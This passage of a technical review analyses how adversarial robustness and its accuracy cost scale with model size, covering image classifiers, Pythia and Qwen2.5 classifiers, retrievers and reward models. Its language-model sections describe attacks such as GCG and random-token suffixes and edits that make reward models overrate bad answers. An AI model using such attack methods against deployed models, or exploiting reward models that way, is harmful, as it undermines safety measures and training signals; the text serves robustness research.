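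The clean–robust gap is 20 points for the largest network, and the ceiling may make up to 9.5 of those impossible to close. The clean cost is measured on unaltered images, so the ceiling doesn't affect it directly, but invalid images can still raise it through training. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that the ten-step training attack turned into something between a horse and a dog. A network that learns to label such images as horses may misclassify some real dogs. Tsipras and colleagues built this conflict into their artificial problem.

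Removing the invalid images doesn't make the test fair for comparing network sizes. The raters saw only images that had fooled one network, so an image it classified correctly could never count as invalid. AutoAttack makes different images for each network, and earlier work that Bartoldson and colleagues cite found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily. If larger networks are more robust, attacks on them may produce more invalid images than attacks on smaller ones, and a single ceiling for all sizes would then understate how much the larger networks have improved.

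## ImageNet models trained on web-scale data

The two CIFAR-10 scaling laws disagree mostly because one group had far more distinct training images. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) also tried using far more images, this time on ImageNet, with training sets of up to about 1.3 billion. (This is a different group from the Wang and colleagues who removed batch normalisation.) Their largest network, with a billion parameters, reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% under AutoAttack, 11.4 points above the previous best robust accuracy. The record alone can't show how much size contributed, because the network was about five times larger than the previous record holder but also used about twelve times the compute and roughly a thousand times as many distinct images.

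### Cheap training first, expensive training second

The method, AdvXL, trains vision transformers in four sizes: ViT-B/16, ViT-L/16, ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14. The letters stand for base, large, huge and giant, and the number is the side of each square patch in pixels. The attacker may change each pixel by up to ε = 4/255 and aim for any wrong answer. According to *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022), which used the same limit, this is harder to defend against than the attacks of Xie and Yuille, which allowed changes four times as large but had to make the model predict one randomly chosen class.

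AdvXL spends a long first stage training on small images with a weak attack. This saves computation because shrinking an image from 224 to 112 pixels on each side cuts the number of 16-pixel patches the transformer processes from 196 to 49. A much shorter second stage uses full-size images and a three-step PGD attack. Wang and colleagues tested variations of this recipe on a ViT-B/16 trained only on ImageNet-1K.

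| First stage | Second stage | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels, 1 attack step | 224 pixels, 3 steps | 75.5% | 54.5% |
| 112 pixels, 1 step (default) | 224 pixels, 3 steps | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| 112 pixels, 3 steps | 224 pixels, 3 steps | 71.8% | 52.5% |
| 112 pixels, 1 step | 224 pixels, 1 step | 75.0% | 50.6% |
| 112 pixels, 1 step | None | 68.5% | 39.3% |

Using small images cuts compute by about three quarters but lowers clean accuracy by 2.5 points and robust accuracy by 2.0. A stronger attack in the first stage adds no robustness. A weaker attack in the second stage lowers robust accuracy by about 2 points and raises clean accuracy by 2, so the number of attack steps in that stage works like a robustness weight.

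Pictures collected from the web come with captions instead of class labels. For these, Wang and colleagues trained the network to match each image to its own caption among the n pairs in a batch:

$$L = -\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i\left(\log\frac{e^{h^T_i\cdot h^I_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{h^T_i\cdot h^I_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{h^I_i\cdot h^T_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{h^I_i\cdot h^T_j/\tau}}\right)$$

Here h^I is the vector the network computes for an image, h^T is the vector for a caption, and τ sets how sharply the loss separates good matches from bad ones. A text network from earlier work by members of the same group supplies the caption vectors. Adversarial training uses this loss in place of the usual one and updates only the image network.

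### Size and data in the same table

Wang and colleagues varied the network, the dataset and the number of images seen in the first stage (counting repeats). The extra datasets are ImageNet-21K (13 million labelled images), LAION-400M (400 million captioned images) and DataComp-1B (about 1.3 billion). The gap column is calculated from their figures.

| Network | Data added to ImageNet-1K | Images seen, first stage | Compute (10^19 FLOPs) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 | Clean–robust gap (points) |
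|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | None | 256M | 0.5 | 73.0% | 52.5% | 20.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | None | 256M | 1.7 | 74.8% | 54.7% | 20.1 |
| ViT-H/14 | None | 256M | 5.7 | 76.5% | 54.9% | 21.6 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256M | 1.7 | 75.8% | 56.1% | 19.7 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789M | 3.4 | 77.2% | 58.3% | 18.9 |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789M | 8.1 | 79.0% | 60.5% | 18.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56B | 8.8 | 80.5% | 62.2% | 18.3 |
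| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12B | 38.6 | 83.3% | 68.2% | 15.1 |

With ImageNet-1K alone, going from ViT-B to ViT-H adds 3.5 points of clean accuracy and 2.4 points of robust accuracy, but only 0.2 points of the robust gain come from the step from ViT-L to ViT-H. When both networks also train on ImageNet-21K, that step adds 2.2 points of robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger networks need more data to use their capacity.

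Data has a larger effect than size. For the ViT-L, adding ImageNet-21K without changing the number of images seen raises clean accuracy by 1.0 point and robust accuracy by 1.4. Training on the same data for about three times as long adds another 1.4 and 2.2. Moving to LAION-400M, with an even longer schedule, adds 3.3 and 3.9. In total, the ViT-L gains 5.7 points of clean accuracy and 7.5 of robust accuracy with no added parameters.

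The comparison is a little unfair to the ViT-H. Its first stage used a two-step attack, which lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 points in the ViT-B tests and left robust accuracy about the same. On the larger datasets, its first-stage images were also 84 pixels wide, which gave it 36 patches per image compared with 49 for the ViT-L. A ViT-H trained exactly like the ViT-L might have gained more from its size.

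The bottom two rows can't separate the effect of size from that of data, because the network, the dataset and the number of images seen all change between them. The paper includes no ViT-B trained on more than ImageNet-1K and no ViT-L trained on DataComp-1B. Wang and colleagues made one comparison of two network sizes on DataComp-1B. They briefly trained both networks further on 336-pixel images and tested them with AutoAttack.

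| Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Compute (10^19 FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-H/14 | 83.9% | 69.8% | 39.6 |
| ViT-g/14 | 83.9% | 71.0% | 63.4 |

The larger network is no more accurate on clean images. Its 1.2-point lead under AutoAttack is less than two standard errors if the errors are independent, because AutoAttack ran on only 5,000 images. The size difference is also unclear. The paper lists 1,013 million parameters for the ViT-g and 304 million for the ViT-H, but a ViT-H normally has about 630 million, and 304 million is the usual size of a ViT-L.

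### Recipes and designs that match the effect of size

Training the ViT-B on full-size images throughout improves its accuracy about as much as switching to a ViT-L and keeping the small images. The ViT-B with full-size images reaches 75.5% clean and 54.5% robust accuracy, and the ViT-L with small images reaches 74.8% and 54.7%. They take about four and three and a half times as much compute, respectively, as the ViT-B with small images.

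Wang and colleagues also list the ViT-B/16 from *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, which was trained on full-size ImageNet-1K images against a two-step attack. It has 76.6% clean accuracy and 53.5% under AutoAttack. The AdvXL ViT-H trained on the same dataset has the same clean accuracy, but it is several times larger and used more than twice the compute. Its robust accuracy is 54.9%, measured with PGD-20, which is usually a weaker test than AutoAttack. Both groups based their training on the same published recipe for standard vision transformers, so the difference comes mainly from the attack, the image size and the number of images seen.

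The effect of network design also depends on model and data size. ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network that comes in the same sizes as the ViT. Trained with the AdvXL recipe on ImageNet-1K, the base ConvNeXt beats the ViT-B by 0.9 points of clean accuracy and 1.7 of robust accuracy. With LAION-400M, the large ConvNeXt is 2.6 and 3.7 points behind the ViT-L. Because the order reverses, measuring accuracy on a different scale, such as log-odds, could not remove this interaction. Between these two settings, clean accuracy rises by 4.0 points for ConvNeXts, compared with 7.5 for ViTs.

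Transformers have also overtaken convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* reports 74.97% robust accuracy using generated images, and its ViT-B/2 beats the WideResNet-70-16 while having a third of the parameters.

### Size within one family of networks

The model package that Croce and colleagues distribute with RobustBench includes several families of ImageNet models that one group trained at more than one size. All accuracies below are under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255. A convolutional stem replaces the step that cuts the image into patches with a few small convolution layers.

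| Family | Sizes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Change in gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 18 to 50 layers | 52.92% to 64.02% | 25.32% to 34.96% | +1.5 |
| XCiT transformer | Small to large | 72.34% to 73.76% | 41.78% to 47.60% | −4.4 |
| ViT with convolutional stem | Small to base | 72.56% to 76.30% | 48.08% to 54.66% | −2.8 |
| ConvNeXt with convolutional stem | Tiny to large | 72.72% to 77.00% | 49.46% to 57.70% | −4.0 |
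| Swin transformer | Base to large | 76.16% to 78.92% | 56.16% to 59.56% | −0.6 |

Clean and robust accuracy generally rise with size in every family, though the medium XCiT has slightly higher clean accuracy (74.04%) than the large one. Training length also varies within a family. According to Wang and colleagues, the base ConvNeXt with a convolutional stem saw 320 million images in adversarial training and the large one only 128 million, so the table may understate the benefit of size in that family.

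The most robust ImageNet network in the package is a Swin-L with 78.62% clean and 59.68% robust accuracy. The package doesn't include the AdvXL networks, and its newest entries are from 2024. The full leaderboard has a few more models.

Differences of a point or two between papers mean little. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports the accuracies of four robust ImageNet networks, with 45 to 198 million parameters, on the same random 1,000 images. Its Swin-L has 62.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, whereas the package gives 59.56% for the same network. The choice of test images probably explains the difference, because the standard error on 1,000 images is about 1.5 points. The least robust of the four, a ResNet-101 with 42.2%, is also the smallest, but it had a shorter training schedule than the others.

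### The missing standard networks

Wang and colleagues report no standard networks with the same design and training data as their robust ones, so their results don't establish whether the clean cost shrinks with size. On ImageNet-1K, the robust ViT-H is 3.5 points more accurate than the robust ViT-B on clean images, so the cost in points shrinks only if a standard ViT gains less than 3.5 points from the same increase in size. The robust error rate falls from 27.0% to 23.5%, or by 13%, so the ratio of robust to standard error shrinks only if the standard error rate also falls by less than 13%. For a standard ViT-B with 80% accuracy, that means a gain of less than 2.6 points. If the gain were 3 points, the cost would shrink in points but grow as a ratio.

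The robust ViT-L gains 5.7 points of clean accuracy from ImageNet-21K, LAION-400M and longer training combined. These changes narrow the gap in clean accuracy between robust and standard models only if a standard ViT-L gains less from them.

The standard accuracy chosen to fill this gap can change even the sign of the measured accuracy loss. The RobustBench package contains one standard ImageNet network, a ResNet-50 with 76.52% accuracy. Its 29 robust ImageNet networks have a mean clean accuracy of 73.0%. Bunzel reports average accuracy losses of 9.48 points relative to the median standard classifier and 17.88 points relative to the best. If his 30 networks are nearly the same as those 29, adding these losses to the mean gives two other possible references, about 82.5% for the median classifier and 90.9% for the best.

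| Standard network used as reference | Accuracy | Clean cost of ViT-B/16, ImageNet-1K (points) | Clean cost of ViT-H/14, DataComp-1B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.5% | 3.5 | −6.8 |
| Median on record | about 82.5% | 9.5 | −0.8 |
| Best on record | about 90.9% | 17.9 | 7.6 |

The cost falls by 10.3 points in every row because the robust network improved by that much. With any fixed reference, the cost must shrink whenever larger robust networks are more accurate, even if standard networks improve just as fast. A fixed reference is useful for measuring how far robust networks are from the best available classifier, but it can't show whether adversarial training lowers accuracy less in a large network than in a small one.

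The same problem arises, less obviously, when the standard and robust models share a design but not training data. Suppose we compare the two robust ViT-Ls, one trained with LAION-400M and one without, to a standard ViT-L trained on ImageNet-1K. The gap in clean accuracy is 5.7 points smaller for the robust model trained with LAION-400M, but a standard network might gain just as much from the same images, so we could wrongly attribute the benefit of the extra data to adversarial training.

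Even a close match doesn't settle which robust training recipe to use. The package has three robust ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, with clean accuracies of 64.02%, 62.56% and 55.62%. These are 12.5, 14.0 and 20.9 points below the standard ResNet-50. The least accurate of the three is also the least robust, so its additional 8.4-point loss relative to the most accurate one brought no gain in robustness.

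### A trend across 36 differently trained models

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, fitted a trend that seems to favour size much more strongly. They tested 36 image models from many laboratories, with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters and 1.2 million to 22 billion training images. Their measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong once they are altered. It falls with the number of parameters:

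$$\text{ASR} = -13.39\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters}) + 141.18$$

A tenfold larger model therefore has an ASR about 13 points lower. In a separate fit against the number of training images, ASR falls by only 3.16 points per tenfold increase.

Larger models usually train on more images, and the correlation in this sample is 0.59. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted size and data together, the effect of size hardly changed (12.53 points per tenfold increase), but the effect of data dropped from 3.16 points to 0.46. These slopes imply that a tenfold larger dataset comes with a model about 1.6 times as large, which accounts for the other 2.7 points.

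AdvXL suggests the opposite. We can estimate the ASR of its networks under PGD-20, because one minus the ASR is roughly robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy. The estimate is 28.1% for the ViT-B and 28.2% for the ViT-H when both train on ImageNet-1K alone. The joint fit predicts a fall of 7.5 points between them, even if the ViT-H is only four times as large, as Wang and colleagues describe it. Training the ViT-H for longer and with DataComp-1B lowers its ASR to 18.1%, a fall of about 10 points. The joint fit predicts a fall of about 1.4 points for a thousand times as many images.

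The two results can both be right, because they measure different things. Zimmerli and colleagues averaged over six kinds of alteration:

- random changes to hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- two kinds of geometric mask laid over the image
- inserted objects
- common corruptions of the image
- artistic renditions of the same classes

None of these alterations comes from an attack that uses the model's gradients, and Zimmerli and colleagues leave such attacks to future work. The standard ResNet-50 in the RobustBench package has an ASR of 100% under AutoAttack (0.00% accuracy), but roughly 50% averaged over these milder alterations. If larger standard models also fail on nearly every image under AutoAttack, their ASR would stay near 100% and the slope would disappear.

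The trend also doesn't show how much clean accuracy is lost to adversarial training, because none of the 36 models is listed as adversarially trained. The ASR couldn't measure that loss anyway, since it leaves out every image that the model gets wrong before the attack. A defence could lower a model's ASR while reducing its clean accuracy by 10 points. Zimmerli and colleagues did fine-tune three ResNet-50s on masked images, which made them more robust to new mask shapes but not to new colours. All three are the same size, so they can't show how a defence scales with model size.

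Even for standard models, the line leaves out large differences in training. It predicts an ASR of about 30% for a SwinV2-L with 198 million parameters, but the measured value is 16.8%. For the largest DINOv2 model, which trained without labels on 142 million curated images, it predicts about 20%, but the measured value is 10.3%. These errors are about as large as the effect of a tenfold change in size. The four DINOv2 models, which range from 23 million to 1.1 billion parameters, are a better test of the effect of size because they share a dataset and a training method. Their ASR does fall with size.

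## Language models from millions to billions of parameters

The 36 image models in Zimmerli and colleagues' trend came from many laboratories, so differences in size were mixed with differences in data and training. Pythia, a family of language models, avoids this problem because every size was trained on the same text with the same procedure. *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (Howe, Zajac and colleagues, 2024) used Pythia to test whether larger language models are harder to attack. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, Mckenzie and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to more tasks, stronger attacks and a second family, Qwen2.5. It found that larger models need fewer adversarial examples to become robust but use more compute to get there, so the cost of robustness shrinks with size if counted in examples and grows if counted in compute.

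### Six yes-or-no tasks

The Pythia models have 14 million to 12 billion parameters. A language model normally predicts the next token (a word or part of one). Howe and colleagues replaced its last layer with one that picks between two labels, then trained the model briefly on each task. The resulting classifiers have 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters.

| Task | Question for the model |
|---|---|
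| Spam | Is this email spam? |
| IMDB | Is this film review positive or negative? |
| PasswordMatch | Are these two strings identical? |
| WordLength | Which of these two words is longer? |
| Helpful | In which of two conversations is the assistant more helpful? |
| Harmless | In which of two conversations is the assistant more harmless? |

The first four tasks were in the 2024 version. The conversations in the other two come from the dataset of Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), who trained assistants on human preferences. (They are not the Bai and colleagues who mixed image classifiers.)

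In the main experiments, the attacker only adds ten tokens to the end of the text, so a spam email is still spam. One attack, RandomToken, tries random strings until one works or the budget runs out. The other, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the model's gradients to improve the ten tokens one swap at a time, and more iterations make it stronger. The experiments measure the attack success rate, which Zimmerli and colleagues also used.

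Without any defence, larger models tended to be harder to attack, but the trend was weak. Each size had three training runs with different seeds, and on IMDB the median attack success rate rose at two points as the models grew. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the early results, reports that randomness from the seed and the pretraining checkpoint could outweigh a doubling of model size, and sometimes a tenfold increase. The choice of checkpoint mattered more than the seed. Pythia has only one pretraining run per size, so even a perfectly smooth trend across its models would leave some doubt about how much was due to size.

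### Fewer examples, more compute

Adversarial training gave a clearer trend. In the 2024 version, each model first trained on 2,000 clean examples. After each round of training, the attacker added 200 adversarial examples, and the model trained again on the larger set. Larger models became robust in fewer rounds, and the attack success rate against them seemed to level off lower.

Howe and colleagues give an example in which the smaller model nevertheless became more robust with less compute. After eight rounds, a model with 17.6 million parameters was more robust than a model with 44.7 million parameters after four. The figures for examples and compute below are calculated from their settings, assuming compute is proportional to parameters times rounds.

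| | 17.6M parameters | 44.7M parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 8 | 4 |
| Adversarial examples, at 200 per round | 1,600 | 800 |
| Compute (millions of parameters × rounds) | 141 | 179 |

The smaller model uses twice as many adversarial examples but about 21% less compute. In their own calculation, Howe and colleagues also found that it took slightly less compute to train.

A model that is k times larger uses about k times as much compute per round, so it saves compute only if it needs fewer than 1/k as many rounds. The larger model here is 2.5 times the size of the smaller one. The smaller model surpassed the larger one's four-round robustness within eight rounds, so the larger model reduced the number of rounds by less than a factor of two, which is not enough to save compute. The 2025 paper reports more generally that scale improves sample efficiency but worsens compute efficiency.

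Whether to compare models by the number of adversarial examples they need or by compute depends on which is scarcer. Howe and colleagues argue that the larger model has a large advantage if people write the attacks by hand, because each example takes a lot of work. If a program generates the attacks, compute is the main constraint, and a smaller model may be the better choice until it stops improving.

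Later versions of the work gave small models more rounds to try to keep compute similar at every size, but limited every model to between 5 and 60 rounds. The table shows how far these limits moved the comparison from equal compute. It does not account for small differences in average attack strength.

| Pythia model | Rounds | Adversarial examples generated | Compute (smallest model = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
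| 14M | 60 | 12,000 | 1 |
| 1B | 8 | 1,600 | 16 |
| 12B | 5 | 1,000 | 127 |

The number of rounds is also a poor unit here, because the attack gets stronger during training. It goes from 8 GCG iterations in the first round to 64 in the last, however many rounds a model has. In round 5, the attack uses 64 iterations on the largest model and about 13 on the smallest.

Howe and colleagues therefore often express compute as a share of pretraining compute. They estimate that pretraining takes 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, and every Pythia model was trained on 300 billion tokens, so pretraining a model with N parameters takes 1.8 × 10^12 × N FLOPs. The compute for a round of adversarial training is also proportional to N, so N cancels out of the share. At 0.5% of pretraining, every model has had about the same number of passes over text, but the largest has used about 1,500 times as many FLOPs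 as the smallest. The share is therefore closer to a count of examples than to a measure of compute. Measured this way, larger models start out more robust and stay more robust, but all sizes improve at similar rates, so some of the large models' apparent advantage in learning from attacks comes from their higher starting robustness.

For Qwen2.5, N doesn't cancel across all sizes. Howe and colleagues estimate that the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, trained on 18 trillion tokens and each larger one on 10.5 trillion, so the same share of pretraining gives the smallest model 1.7 times as many passes. The Qwen2.5 models also showed less difference between sizes when they faced a stronger attack than the one they had trained on.

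### Attacks that succeed always or never

Attack success rates are bounded between 0% and 100%, so a real difference in robustness between model sizes can disappear when an attack is strong enough to fool nearly every model or weak enough to fool almost none. In the invented example below, every tenfold increase in size lowers the log-odds of a successful attack by exactly 1, whatever the attack.

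| Attack | Small model | 10 times larger | 100 times larger | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 4.7% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 4 |
| Medium | 73.1% | 50.0% | 26.9% | 46 |
| Strong | 99.3% | 98.2% | 95.3% | 4 |

Howe and colleagues set the attack strength separately for each task, which helps keep success rates away from 0% and 100%. All model sizes face the same attack within a task, so their ranking is informative, but the strength of the size trend can't be compared between tasks. If we tested one task with the medium attack and another with the strong one, size would seem to matter eleven times as much in the first. Even within a task, attack success rates may be near 100% for the smallest models while varying more among the larger ones. Howe and colleagues suspect this is why the small models seemed to vary less from checkpoint to checkpoint.

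Saturation may also explain why one finding changed between versions. In the 2024 version, Howe and colleagues trained models against RandomToken and then attacked them with 10 iterations of GCG. Robustness transferred well in models with more than 100 million parameters, where attack success was below 25% after four rounds of training. For smaller models it was still near 70% after ten. They suggested that this transfer might emerge at a sufficient scale. Later versions used 128 iterations of GCG, and attack success against most models never fell below 50%. Larger models were still more robust, but probably because they started out more robust, and smaller models gained more from the training. The training procedure had also changed, so the stronger attack may not fully explain the different results, but a threshold at 100 million parameters now looks doubtful.

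Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, measured how much more effective a weak attack can make a defence look than it really is. They attacked a retriever, a model that searches a large collection for passages relevant to a query, by making small edits to irrelevant passages until one ranked first.

| Retriever | Success of smaller search (128 steps) | Success of larger search (512 steps) |
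|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.16% | 99.66% |
| Adversarially trained | 9.28% | 78.01% |
| Difference | 62.9 points | 21.7 points |

The defence seems to lose two thirds of its benefit under the larger search, but in log-odds the difference grows from 3.2 to 4.4. Neither measure is very reliable when attack success is near 100%. The percentages are consistent with a test of 291 attacks in which only one attack on the standard model failed under the larger search. If two had failed, the log-odds difference would be 3.7.

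Tamber and colleagues also count the edits an attack needs, which can distinguish two models even when the attack eventually succeeds against both. A medium-strength combined defence raised the average from 63 steps to 163 for the same kind of edits, though attack success fell only from 99.7% to 93.5%.

### When attacker and defender both spend more

A similar idea lies behind Howe and colleagues' comparison of attack and defence. They fix a low success rate (5% in an intermediate version, 2% in the final one) and ask how much compute GCG needs to reach it on a single text. This amount has no upper limit, so it doesn't saturate. They plot it against the compute spent on adversarial training, both as shares of pretraining compute and on logarithmic axes. If the points fall on a straight line, then

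$$\log_{10}\frac{A}{P} = s\,\log_{10}\frac{D}{P} + b$$

where A is the attack compute, D the adversarial training compute and P the pretraining compute. The slope s says how many factors of ten the attacker must add when the defender adds one. At s = 1 they are at parity, and below 1 the attacker has the advantage.

Suppose, for illustration, that s is 0.5. When the defender doubles D, the attacker needs only 2^0.5, or about 1.41, times as much compute to keep the same success rate. An attacker who also doubles their compute therefore has about 1.41 times as much as they need and will succeed more often than before.

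In the intermediate version, the slope was below 1 for IMDB. For Spam, it was near 1 for smaller models and possibly below 1 for larger ones. The 2025 paper concludes that attack scaling outpaces adversarial training across all the models studied.

Model size mostly changes b rather than the slope s. The clearest effect Howe and colleagues report is that attacks on larger models take more compute, even as a share of pretraining compute. Size made little difference to the slope on IMDB and may have lowered it on Spam.

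A defender can therefore use more compute in two ways. If they do more adversarial training on the same model, the compute an attacker needs rises by less than the defender's. If they train a model ten times larger and keep D/P the same, pretraining and adversarial training both take ten times as much compute. The attacker's compute also rises tenfold because the larger model takes more compute to run, and it rises further because b is higher. This fits the 2025 paper's suggestion that larger adversarially trained models "might give defense the advantage in the long run".

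I consider that only a possibility. It requires b to keep rising beyond the sizes tested, and a slope that falls with size, as it may on Spam, would make it less likely. The target success rate is also hard to measure precisely, because 2% of 500 validation texts is only ten successful attacks.

The comparison also covers only growth rates and omits how much compute each side uses today. Howe and colleagues' formulas imply that 128 iterations of GCG on a 1,000-token text, each computing one gradient and trying 128 candidate edits, use roughly 0.002% of pretraining compute at any Pythia size. Adversarial training at 0.5% of pretraining compute uses about 270 times as much. The defender trains once for all texts, while the attacker spends compute on each text, so an attacker who wants thousands of successes could still use more compute overall.

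### The missing clean accuracies

All of these costs are for making a model robust or breaking a robust one. None is the clean cost, which is the accuracy a model loses on clean inputs after adversarial training. After standard fine-tuning, every Pythia model in the 2024 version had more than 83% clean accuracy on all four tasks, and larger models generally did better. Howe and colleagues show clean accuracy after adversarial training only in plots. Computing the clean cost by size would require a table of each model's clean accuracy on each task before and after adversarial training, averaged over seeds.

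Such a table would also need a bigger test set. The later versions evaluate on 500 clean texts, which gives a standard error of about 1 point at 95% accuracy. If the errors are independent, the change in the loss of clean accuracy between two model sizes has a standard error of about 2 points, so a loss that fell from 2 points to 1 could not be distinguished from noise.

The training schedule would also confound the comparison. Each round trains on 1,000 texts, of which 200 are adversarial in the first round, 400 in the second, 600 in the third and 800 from then on. Over a whole run, adversarial texts make up 78% of the data for the smallest model and 56% for the largest. In Xie and Yuille's ImageNet experiments, raising the share of adversarial images at a fixed model size greatly lowered clean accuracy. If text classifiers behave the same way, the smallest Pythia models would lose more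 clean accuracy partly because a larger share of their training texts was adversarial.

As with Zimmerli and colleagues' image models, the attack success rate can't replace the missing figures. A model with 95% clean accuracy and a 20% attack success rate classifies 76% of attacked texts correctly. If a defence cut clean accuracy to 85% and the attack success rate to 10.6%, robust accuracy would still be 76%, but the plots would show the attack success rate almost halving.

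### Reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters

Tamber and colleagues studied robustness in models that score text, including retrievers and the reward models that rate a chatbot's answers to guide its training. An attack on a reward model succeeds if an edited bad answer outscores the good one. This defines failure clearly without requiring a judgment about which outputs are harmful.

To study the effect of model size, they tested Skywork-Reward-V2, a set of strong reward models trained on 26 million pairs of answers and, as far as they know, without adversarial training. Three of the four attacks edit a bad answer, using crude changes to letters and words, token swaps guided by gradients, or swaps suggested by another language model. The fourth inserts an unrelated sentence into a good answer and succeeds if the score goes up.

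| Attack success rate | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude edits | 86.0% | 57.3% | 84.0% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 86.3% | 68.3% | 88.0% |
| Model-suggested swaps | 95.0% | 89.7% | 93.7% |
| Inserted sentence | 0.46% | 0.56% | 2.01% |

The 3B model resists edits best, and the largest model is the most easily fooled by an irrelevant sentence. The average number of edits needed also peaks at 3B for all three editing attacks, so saturation does not explain the lack of a steady trend.

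Chance in the choice of prompts can't explain the peak. Each editing attack targeted three bad answers for each of 100 prompts, and even if each prompt counts as one observation, the 29-point fall in crude-edit success from 1B to 3B is nearly five standard errors. But other differences between the models might explain it. There is only one model per size, and the 8B model started from Llama 3.1 while the others started from Llama 3.2. Howe and colleagues found large differences between Pythia checkpoints of a single size, so three models are too few to tell a dip from ordinary variation. They do show that a larger and better reward model isn't automatically more robust.

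Tamber and colleagues also trained their own reward models at 3B and 8B parameters, both without adversarial training and with a combination of four kinds of it at medium and high strength. They report average accuracy on two benchmarks of human preferences and the loss on clean development data, so any drop in clean performance can be measured directly at both sizes. The last three columns are calculated from the reported results.

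| Reward model | Clean accuracy | Clean loss | Clean cost (points) | Error ratio | Change in clean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, standard | 63.3% | 0.184 | – | – | – |
| 3B, medium | 62.9% | 0.177 | 0.4 | 1.01 | −0.007 |
| 3B, high | 62.9% | 0.182 | 0.4 | 1.01 | −0.002 |
| 8B, standard | 66.9% | 0.157 | – | – | – |
| 8B, medium | 67.8% | 0.154 | −0.9 | 0.97 | −0.003 |
| 8B, high | 67.1% | 0.158 | −0.2 | 0.99 | +0.001 |

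Adversarial training lowers the 3B model's accuracy by 0.4 points and raises the 8B model's by 0.9 points, so the cost changes sign. This makes the relative change in cost, a fall of 325%, meaningless. A power law can't describe the trend because it never crosses zero. The cost can still be measured in points or as a ratio of error rates, which passes through 1 when the cost changes sign. If the change of sign is real, no order-preserving change of the accuracy scale can remove it, whereas such a change could remove the shrinkage in cost in Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks.

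The evidence that the cost shrinks between 3B and 8B is weak. At medium strength, the cost differs by only 1.3 points between the two sizes, with one run at each. Seventeen adversarially trained 3B models, covering different methods and strengths, have average accuracies from 62.7% to 64.3%, a spread of 1.6 points. The clean loss shows the opposite trend, since adversarial training at medium strength lowers it by 0.007 at 3B but only 0.003 at 8B.

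We also don't know how much robustness the 8B model gained. Tamber and colleagues attacked their 3B models, where the medium-strength combination cut the success rate of gradient-guided swaps from 95.3% to 64.7%, but used the 8B models to train chatbots. They also reused the strengths tuned at 3B for the 8B models, and the same setting may produce a different balance at a different size, as with the robustness weight in Wu and colleagues' wide networks.

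Benchmark accuracy may miss part of the benefit of robustness at 8 billion parameters. The high-strength reward model has a slightly worse clean loss than the standard one, yet an AI judge preferred the chatbots trained with it by 0.07 to 0.10 on a scale from −2 to 2. Training pushes a chatbot toward answers that its reward model overrates, so a reward model that resists attack is useful even without an attacker.

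Preference training of the kind that Bai, Jones and colleagues studied teaches a model to be helpful and harmless, so the resulting gains or losses in its benchmark scores don't show how resisting attacks affects capability.
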